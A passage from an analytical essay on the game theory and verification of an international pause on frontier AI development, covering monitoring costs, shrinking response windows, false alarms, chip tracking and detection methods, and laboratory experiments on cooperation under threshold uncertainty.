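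1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly decides whether to pause or advance.
3. If only one advances, monitoring produces proof at a constant average rate, so a breakout that is still secret has the same chance of discovery each month.
4. If the proof arrives within the response window, the deceived state decides whether to restart its own programme. Restarting gives both states 1.0.

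The chance of timely detection is then

d = 1 − e^(−findings per month × months in the response window)

Monitoring deters cheating only if the deceived state would respond to what it discovers. That state gets 1.0 from restarting development and 0.6 from waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. In Gan's breakdown of this 0.4 gain, restarting recovers control worth 1.2 on average, allowing for the chance of a catastrophe, but loses 0.8 to development spending and added danger. If restarting were dangerous or expensive enough, the deceived state would do better by waiting, and monitoring would deter nobody.

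The next step is to find the least monitoring that deters a breakout. A breakout has a payoff of 3.2 if it stays secret and 1.0 if the other state discovers it in time. A 32% chance of timely detection lowers the average to 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement. If the window for detection is 12 months, monitoring must produce an average of 0.032 findings per month to reach that chance. The average wait for proof is then 31 months, far longer than the window, but the monitoring still deters because the 32% chance of being caught in time removes the expected gain from cheating.

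Neither state will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a mutual race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the number of findings per month, so the states will fund at most 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is possible when the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than 1.5. At the start of the pause, that minimum costs 0.86, which leaves each state with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

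At this level of monitoring, cheating is not worth the risk, but a state that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The other state is therefore badly exposed if it has misjudged how much its rival wants to win. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would cost 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that each state gains from the agreement. Even spending the whole 1.5 on monitoring would give only a 49% chance of detection at the start.

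With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between keeping the agreement and cheating, so the slightest suspicion makes racing the better choice. By the method used for the running example, raising the chance of detection to 40% would lower the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 100% to 57%, at a cost of 1.15. Monitoring above the minimum therefore turns Gan's prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as Gan acknowledges.

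### Why a pause runs out of time

In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The leader therefore starts with 12 months to respond, assuming it can restart instantly.

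During an agreed pause, neither state's AI gets more capable, but both continue to install chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. The states can use it to serve customers and do safety research, but a state that decided to cheat would have it available for a breakout. The later the breakout begins, the more computing power the cheat has and the sooner it catches up. The gap in capability looks the same throughout, while the time needed to close it shrinks:

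| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race would yield a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires. The break-even point is month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. A fixed standard for inspectors would also become outdated, because discovering a breakout after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

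Changing Gan's assumptions one at a time moves this date:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

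Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so gives each state more to lose by breaking it. Gan assumes that this research doesn't make AI more capable. The overlap between safety and capability work suggests that some of it does, which could help a cheat catch up and offset part of the gain. After 31.8 months, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, a breakout would no longer have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

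Growing computing power shrinks the window, so an agreement could also limit new data centres. If that growth stopped completely, the window would stay the same length.

The agreement ends on a particular date in Gan's analysis because the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The running example shows what changes if the shared danger is large enough to create an assurance game. Suppose that both states face Gan's shrinking window and that monitoring would detect 75% of breakouts within 12 months:

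| Month of the pause | Chance of timely detection | Required trust (c = 8) | Required trust (c = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 12 | 63% | 74% | 25% |
| 18 | 56% | 88% | 29% |
| 24 | 48% | Restraint impossible | 34% |

If the loss is 8, no level of trust is enough to sustain the agreement by month 24. If it is 24, the required trust doubles over the same period but cannot exceed 67%, the level needed without any detection. Two states that fear the larger loss and trust each other could therefore keep their agreement after the point when states that fear only the smaller loss can no longer be deterred.

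### Why close rivals have less time

In Roussel and colleagues' model, shared danger creates an assurance game only between close rivals. Gan finds that close rivals have the least time to respond to a breakout. The follower in his main example is slow to catch up because it depends heavily on learning from the leader. A follower that is also six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the states would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between them could at least begin.

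If the states are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so there is no window unless the cheat needs a lead of some size to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead is six months of full-speed progress, Gan's agreement can't begin. If it is nine months, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4. The earlier point about decisive advantage therefore matters for close rivals, whose agreement is much easier to protect if a small lead in AI gives little advantage.

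The last workable date also depends on the share of control each state expects from a race. In the main example, each would get half if both raced. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and find a breakout more tempting, and the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Greater danger doesn't always give the states more time. In Gan's simulation, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than resume racing, and at first its threat to do so isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the states gain so little from restraint that they stop paying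 for monitoring almost at once.

### What the dates depend on

Gan describes these dates as consequences of his inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each calculation covers one decision at one date, so it ignores the possibility that states would comply to protect later rounds of the agreement.

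One of his assumptions may overstate what a follower gains by breaking out. In the model, the leader loses its position when the follower overtakes the leader's paused programme. But even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader noticed nothing for 36 months, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to attack.

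Monitoring also looks cheaper because its assumed cost covers resources but not the loss of military and economic secrets that Vaynman and Volpe warn of in Kreps and colleagues' collection. If each state valued those secrets as highly as the resources it spent, the total cost of monitoring would double, and Gan's agreement could not begin.

He also assumes that every finding is true and that both states know it. Real inspectors would sometimes suspect an innocent state, and that mistake could end an agreement both sides were keeping.

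### How a false alarm could end a sound agreement

Ten months into a pause, inspectors might see a data centre using electricity in a pattern that resembles a large training run, when the cause is an ordinary commercial job. The owner's government would deny cheating, but so would a guilty government. The other government would be running out of time to respond if the denial were false, so it would restart its programme as a precaution. The first government, which did nothing wrong, would believe its rival had used a pretext to break the agreement. It would then restart too, and each government would have evidence that the other wanted to race.

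Such mistakes become likely over a long pause. If inspectors have a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each of the two states, the chance of at least one false alarm over 36 months is just over half. If both governments always responded to a false alarm by racing, a pause between two honest states would be more likely to fail than to last.

Let f be the chance that a false alarm ends an agreement both states are keeping. The required trust becomes

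required trust = (g ÷ c) × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

With a shared loss of 24, a 50% chance of timely detection reduces the required trust from 67% to 33%. If there is also a 50% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, the required trust returns to 67%, because monitoring that is as likely to flag an honest state as a cheating one gives no protection.

O'Neill objects to rating a verification system by its chance of detection alone, as American intelligence agencies did in the 1970s, because a government could score 100% by declaring a violation whatever the evidence. Adding checks can also make false alarms more common, because an honest state has to pass all of them, while a cheat needs to get past only the weakest. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%.

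### When to act on an alarm

A government that receives an alarm has to decide whether to believe it, and it should demand stronger evidence before restarting the race if it expects a larger shared loss from racing. With a shared loss of 24, the government gains 16 by restarting if the rival is cheating (36 instead of 20) but loses 24 if the rival is honest (36 instead of 60), so it should restart only if it thinks cheating is more than 60% likely. With a shared loss of 8, it still gains 16 if the rival is cheating but loses only 8 if the rival is honest, so it should restart once it thinks cheating is more than 33% likely.

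O'Neill shows that the answer also depends on what the government believed before the alarm. Suppose an alarm has a 50% chance of going off if the rival is cheating and a 5% chance if it is honest. After an alarm, a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 10% should raise it to 53%, and one that started at 20% should raise it to 71%. With a shared loss of 24, the first should keep the agreement and the second should restart, although both have the same evidence and reason correctly.

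Better verification can even make an alarm less convincing. Suppose new equipment raises the chance of detecting a cheat to 90%, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm. A rival that knows this is less likely to cheat, so the government might now put the probability of cheating at only 2%. After an alarm, it should raise that estimate to just 27%. O'Neill argues that a government may reasonably prefer such a system, because it doubts the alarm as a result of the system deterring cheating.

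Doubting alarms is riskier in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, if a government stops responding to alarms, its rival no longer has a reason not to cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that games between inspectors and those they inspect typically have an equilibrium in which the players choose their moves partly at random, so some cheating continues. In an assurance game, a rival that fears the race and believes the government is holding back does not want to exploit the government's patience. The government can therefore ask for an explanation or a second inspection without inviting a breakout, as long as it is right about what its rival wants.

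Inspectors could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real cheating. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines this problem for detectors that pick up antineutrinos from nuclear fuel. Inspectors have to keep false alarms below 5%, and the inspected country can arrange its reactors so that meeting this limit requires a higher alarm threshold. This makes a real diversion of nuclear material harder to detect.

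Longer observation can reduce both kinds of error. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests electricity use in five-minute periods, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, so an innocent data centre would set off almost three a day. The paper therefore also considers a rule that counts suspicious periods over a whole day and raises an alarm only if there are too many to be chance. This rule produced two false alarms in 2,000 day-long trials without hidden training. Training runs that are harder to detect need longer observation.

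But checking an alarm leaves less time to respond. In Gan's model, a one-month delay before restarting makes the agreement end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and a month spent confirming the evidence would have the same effect. For the follower that can catch up in 4.4 months, that month would take up almost a quarter of the response window.

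## Establishing what inspectors could detect

In the running example, a 75% chance of timely detection was enough to lower the required trust to 50%, even at a shared loss of 8. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards aim higher, for a roughly 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Whether AI inspectors could come close to that depends mostly on if the cheating happens at a site they already know about.

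AI inspectors would mostly track computing power, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI cannot do without it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the task into controlling new chips, monitoring the chips in declared data centres, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI needs less hardware.

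### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to control because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient today, leaving politics aside. Inspectors with a full count of chips would know how large a breakout could be, but not what the chips were being used for.

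Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

American export controls have already been a test of chip tracking, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so on the median estimate more than half of the smuggled chips left no public trace. An agreement should do better, since China had no duty to declare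 these chips and no inspectors could look for them there. But the first count would still miss any chips a state had already hidden.

The start of an agreement is therefore a dangerous time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a staged start, in which states declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. This would give intelligence services time to build up their search, but a state that planned to cheat could use that time to move chips out of its smaller sites.

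### Looking for buildings

Satellites can search without anyone's permission, and the best clue is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how that clue fades:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
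| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one cited test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Even when analysts find a site, they can't measure its capacity precisely. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the site's cooling fans run.

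Electricity records would help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would need utilities to cooperate, and a government that wanted to cheat could order the utilities to falsify the records. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

All of these methods exist now. They work well against companies that aren't trying to hide, but much less well against a government that is. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that searchers could not rule it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that no single method of detection would rule out a secret underwater site, but that several together would make one much harder to keep secret.

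### Watching declared data centres

A state could also cheat by training a forbidden model in a data centre it had declared for ordinary business. Inspectors have a much better chance of detecting this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds that its test works against most ways of disguising a training run's electricity use, and that the disguises that weaken it make training slower or less efficient. Even the best-disguised runs set off the test several times as often as innocent work does.

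Suppose that innocent work triggers the test in 1% of five-minute periods and a disguised training run triggers it in 3%. After a week, inspectors would have about 20 suspicious periods from a data centre doing innocent work and about 60 from one hiding a training run. If the periods were independent, a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. A week is much shorter than the 4.4 months that even Gan's fastest follower needs to catch up, and a disguise that slows the training gives inspectors more time.

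Power readings can suggest that training is going on, but they can't show which model it produced. To identify the model, inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and check that it gives the declared result, or use chips that record the computations they run. Much of this technology is unfinished. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed mechanisms built into chips as a subject for research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the monitoring technology for one proposed agreement would take one to two years to prepare. The cost looks modest beside what states spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

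A complete shutdown would need less new technology to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can verify that a data centre is switched off even if they cannot tell what its chips do when it is running. An agreement that lets the chips keep serving customers or doing safety research depends much more on tools that are still in development.

### Insiders and spies

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that the leakiest part of any security project is the people inside, never the architecture. An informer can reveal what a building is for, which a satellite can't. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, but a secret AI project that took over an existing building might need only a few hundred.

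If each of 500 insiders had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one would do so is 39% within 12 months, but only 17% within 4.4 months. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented. A police state could lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them, while laws that protect informers and offer them asylum might raise it. Governments could also notice if well-known researchers vanished from their usual jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes monitoring of researchers' employment among its proposals.

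Both governments already have intelligence from spies and intercepted messages, which inspectors can use to decide where to look. The limits of this intelligence are difficult to judge from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site it could find, and they note that a careful cheat can suppress the signals it relies on. Secret sources are also hard to use as evidence, because a government that is sure its rival is cheating may be unable to convince anyone else without endangering the informer.

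The methods are more useful together. If satellites had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site within a year and informers independently had a 39% chance, the combined chance would be 57%. That would be just enough to deter cheating at a shared loss of 8. At a shared loss of 24, it would lower the required trust from 67% to 29%. But a cheater that hid its site well would probably choose its staff well too, so the true combined chance would be lower.

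### How long a hidden project would need

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power a state could hide. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would account for their existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both sides are competent, and that the United States finds no unambiguous evidence of a violation. They give an 80% chance that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for fifteen of the largest sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. The estimate covers what China could divert before the deal starts and does not account for the chance that someone finds the chips afterwards.

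Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, reports that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, inspectors could be slow to detect such a project and still find it in time.

Gan's windows are much shorter because he has the cheating country break out with its whole national programme. His model can also give a rough estimate of how long a hidden project would take. It assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a project with a twentieth of the chips works at 22% of the speed. The follower that would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months would then need about 22 months, if its hidden stock of chips didn't grow. This is still far less than a decade, partly because catching up with a paused leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage.

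Hiding a smaller share of a country's chips slows a secret project, which gives informers more time. With 500 insiders, the chance that one of them talks rises from 17% over 4.4 months to 60% over 22. If the slower project needed only 100 people, the chance would be 17% again. Hiding fewer chips therefore makes discovery in time less likely only if the staff shrinks faster than the schedule grows.

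All these figures rest on judgement, since no government has yet searched for a hidden AI project under a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends exercises in which experts play the cheat. Repeating them could at least show which methods fail and how quickly inspectors find what has been hidden.

### When training takes fewer chips

Proposed agreements forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and Koopmanschap and Barten list limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The limit determines how small a hidden site inspectors have to find. If each hidden H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a forbidden run would take:

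| Hidden chips | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

To break the highest limit, a cheat has to run a hard-to-hide site for most of a year. A cheat can break the lowest limit within a month, using a site that satellites would probably miss. A lower limit keeps the world further from dangerous systems but is harder to verify.

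Better algorithms push agreements towards lower limits, because each year they reduce the computation needed to train a model with the same abilities. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds a year. A training run that would take 10,000 hidden chips eight years if it started today would take about ten and a half months if it started two years from now, and five weeks if it started four years from now. A freeze on new data centres would not prevent this, because researchers can improve algorithms without new hardware. An agreement could restrict such research, but inspectors would find it much harder to track than chips.

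Engineers are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Clark (2025) describes a method that reduces the peak load on the connections between sites by having them exchange the model in parts, one after another, instead of all at once. His example of a model trained across sites, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by frontier standards. If the method works for much larger models, ten buildings of 1,000 chips could do the work of one building of 10,000, and inspectors who would recognise the large site in satellite images might miss all ten small ones. Informers would become more important, since ten sites need more guards, technicians and deliveries than one.

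### The price of openness

Vaynman and Volpe's worry about what else inspectors would learn applies to other weapons as well as AI. As Gan notes, Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is why states seldom agree to limit weapons of any kind. To check for secret training, inspectors need to know where a country's chips are and what they are doing, and a rival that knows this also knows what to bomb and what to steal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can reveal cheating without leaving the inspected state exposed, and for many weapons no such level exists.

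The running example shows how fear of losing control affects this. In RAND's payoff table, mutual restraint is worth more than a mutual race by exactly the shared loss. Even a state that is certain of its rival's honesty therefore won't accept inspections that expose secrets worth more than that:

| Shared loss | Timely detection needed for 50% required trust | Most that exposed secrets can be worth |
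|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 8 |
| 16 | 50% | 16 |
| 24 | 25% | 24 |

A state that fears the danger less needs more inspection to deter it from cheating, but it will accept less. If inspections with a 25% chance of detecting cheating exposed secrets worth 6, and inspections with a 75% chance exposed secrets worth 18, two states with a shared loss of 24 could agree on either level. Two states with a shared loss of 8 could accept only the lower level, which would be too weak to stop them from cheating. A state also can't take its secrets back if the agreement collapses, so it has reason to be careful about what it reveals in the first months.

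AI secrets are becoming more valuable. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, a statement to an American congressional commission, Lohn (2026) says that leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cyberattacks. He adds that China couldn't try out Anthropic's model Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold thousands of newly found software flaws that a spy would want. Inspectors in one of their data centres would be close to all of this. However, the rival may already have a way in. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report warning that weaknesses in existing American data centres could doom a superintelligence project from the start. Inspections would add less to the loss if a rival could already steal much of this without them.

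Most proposed remedies aim to show inspectors whether a state is complying and nothing else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines ideal verification as demonstrating that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. A power meter outside a data centre, for example, reveals little about the model inside. Cryptographic proofs of training could let a developer show that it had trained a permitted model without handing the model over. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable approaches exist for some agreements and that near-term research could reduce both the cost and the security concerns. This conclusion carries some weight because the analysis makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties, as IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* explains.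 The analysis is less hopeful about detailed limits on AI in weapons, where it expects severe political obstacles.

These remedies protect secrets at declared sites, where inspectors already have the best chance of catching a cheat, but they help much less in the search for hidden sites. A cryptographic proof can show what a known chip did, but not that a military bunker contains no other chips. Inspectors would have to enter the bunker to check, and a government may refuse because it keeps weapons there that are unrelated to AI. It could cover equipment or let inspectors measure only heat and electricity, but every restriction also makes cheating easier to hide.

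### Knowing the rival's strength

Inspectors may also discover how capable a rival's AI is, which can make a race more dangerous even if nobody steals anything. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race to the bottom that helps explain why. In the model, a competitor raises its score by giving up safety, which raises the risk of disaster by the same amount if it wins.

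Take two states whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and which value only a safe victory. If each knows its own capability but not its rival's, the best choice for each is a safety level of half its own capability. A state at 0.8 therefore chooses 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster if it wins. If both capabilities are public, a laggard will give up all safety for a chance to win. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead:

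| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

After disclosure, the leading state chooses more safety if it learns it is far ahead and less if it learns its rival is close. These effects cancel over all possible pairs of capabilities, so the average risk is 67% with or without disclosure. If the states didn't know even their own capabilities, both would choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk would be 50%, because neither could tell how much safety it had to give up to win.

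Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also compare safety choices under different information about national capabilities. According to Gan, they mainly ask how the danger depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. In the example above, a less decisive race is safer. If a safe defeat is worth half as much as a safe victory, the laggard has something to lose and won't give up all its safety. The leader can then choose a safety level twice its lead, so a lead of 0.1 brings a risk of 80% instead of 90%.

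These calculations assume that somebody will win the race, so they apply to an agreement that only slows development or one that may soon collapse. Under a halt, a state mainly needs to know whether its rival has stopped. Inspectors could report that neither side had done any forbidden training, and they would not have to publish test scores or details of either side's best models. Close rivals have the most reason to prefer such a report, because each would learn that the other was holding back but not how little progress it would need to overtake the other.

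## Comparing the theory with experiments and past arms control

The theory predicts that two states will hold back once they fear the race enough and trust each other enough. Nobody has tested this on a real race to build AI, but economists have had people play similar games for small sums of money. The Cold War also left a record of how states handled weapons that could endanger everyone.

### A shared catastrophe for ten players

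*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) came closest to testing whether fear of a shared disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the experiment, 400 students at a German university played in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, so a chip always returned less to its buyer than it cost. But unless the group bought at least 150 chips, every member lost €15. A separate €20 ensured that nobody lost their own money. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

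An equal share of the target is 15 chips, which costs €6. Leaving out the €20, the payoffs for a student whose nine partners all do the same thing are:

| | Others buy 15 each | Others buy none |
|---|---|---|
| **Student buys 15** | R = €12.50 | S = −€9.25 |
| **Student buys none** | T = €2.75 | P = −€4.00 |

This is an assurance game. Buying nothing saves a student €5.25 and the shared loss is €15, so if the other nine act as a group, the student needs to be at least 35% confident (5.25 ÷ 15) that they will do their part. If they choose independently, the student needs to be about 89% confident in each of them.

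Some groups knew all the rules exactly. For others, a spinning wheel later decided the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both:

| What the group didn't know | Groups that averted the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

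When the students knew how many chips they needed, fear of the shared loss almost always led them to buy enough. The two failures in the first row each happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised, which shows that one defector can do a lot of damage in a large group. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't hurt cooperation, as theory predicts for players who care about the average loss. But cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know how many chips would be enough.

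### Why an unknown danger point brings the dilemma back

If the number of chips needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents, but pays €1 for the chip. Each student therefore does better by buying fewer chips, even though each chip is worth €2 to the group. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, although the catastrophe is as bad as before.

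Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty it takes to cause this. If the range is ten chips wide, a student who withholds one chip from a group aiming for the top of the range adds 10 points to the chance of catastrophe. This costs the student €1.50 on average, more than the chip would have. If the range is 20 chips wide, withholding a chip adds only 5 points, which costs 75 cents, so it pays to withhold. The game should change when the range is about 16 chips wide:

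| Chips needed | Predicted game | Groups sure to avert the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Assurance game | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Assurance game | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups, not a repeat of the experiment. In the second row, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups on the other side of the dividing line did much worse, although the range was only ten chips wider.

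In the 2012 experiment, groups that didn't know how many chips were needed proposed higher targets than groups that did, but then bought about half as many chips. Answers to a questionnaire suggest that students used their proposals to encourage others to buy, as an untrustworthy state would use a promise of restraint.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger threshold than when they face none.

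### Whether AI has a known danger point

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it. RAND's payoff table leaves out this uncertainty by allowing only two moves and assuming that either state can cause the whole shared loss by racing alone. Suppose instead that each racer in the running example contributes half of the loss of 24. A state that races alone then gains 16 from speed and adds only 12 to its own expected loss, so T is 64 while R is 60. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though a mutual race is as dangerous as before.

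The poker chips had this effect because each one made so little difference. A national programme to build superintelligence adds much more to the danger than one chip, so two governments choosing between a full race and a halt may still be in an assurance game. But they may also have options in between. A state could train a model slightly larger than an agreement allows, or skip a few tests, and each small step might bring more advantage than danger.

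An agreement could set its limits far below any level that experts consider dangerous. This would be safer, but it would make small violations nearly harmless and so more tempting. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, explains that when countries know where the threshold is, the threat of catastrophe enforces an agreement to stay clear of it. If the limits were far below the threshold, inspectors and penalties would have to enforce them instead. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by making it costly for countries to stay out. Governments that control chip factories might similarly refuse to supply chips to a state outside an AI agreement.

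Better research on where control fails might not help much unless it was very precise. Groups that knew the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips, which is within 7%, failed every time. A larger loss from catastrophe would help more. By the same formula, a loss of at least €95 would make cooperation an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips. A government that regards loss of control as far worse than defeat could therefore be in an assurance game without knowing where control fails. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test such a large loss, and students risking €15 are a weak guide to how governments would behave when facing one.

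### How much trust people show in a stag hunt

Even when players know they are in an assurance game, they have to decide whether to trust each other. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had students play 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Choosing stag together always paid 90 points and choosing hare together paid 60, but the payoffs for choosing differently varied from game to game. The required trust therefore varied too. Six of the games show the pattern and its exceptions:

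| Required trust | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 89% | 39% | 11% |

In the running example with a shared loss of 24, the required trust is 67%. In the laboratory game with the same requirement, fewer than half of the students chose stag at first, and only a tenth did by the end. Experience made cooperation more common in the easiest games and less common in most of the hard ones.

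Students chose stag more often when it was the risk-dominant, or safer, choice (required trust below 50%), but risk dominance didn't guarantee that outcome. In one game with a required trust of 43%, more than 90% of students in one session chose stag by the later rounds, compared with fewer than 20% in another. Two pairs of states with the same fears could also reach opposite results, depending on how their first moves turned out.

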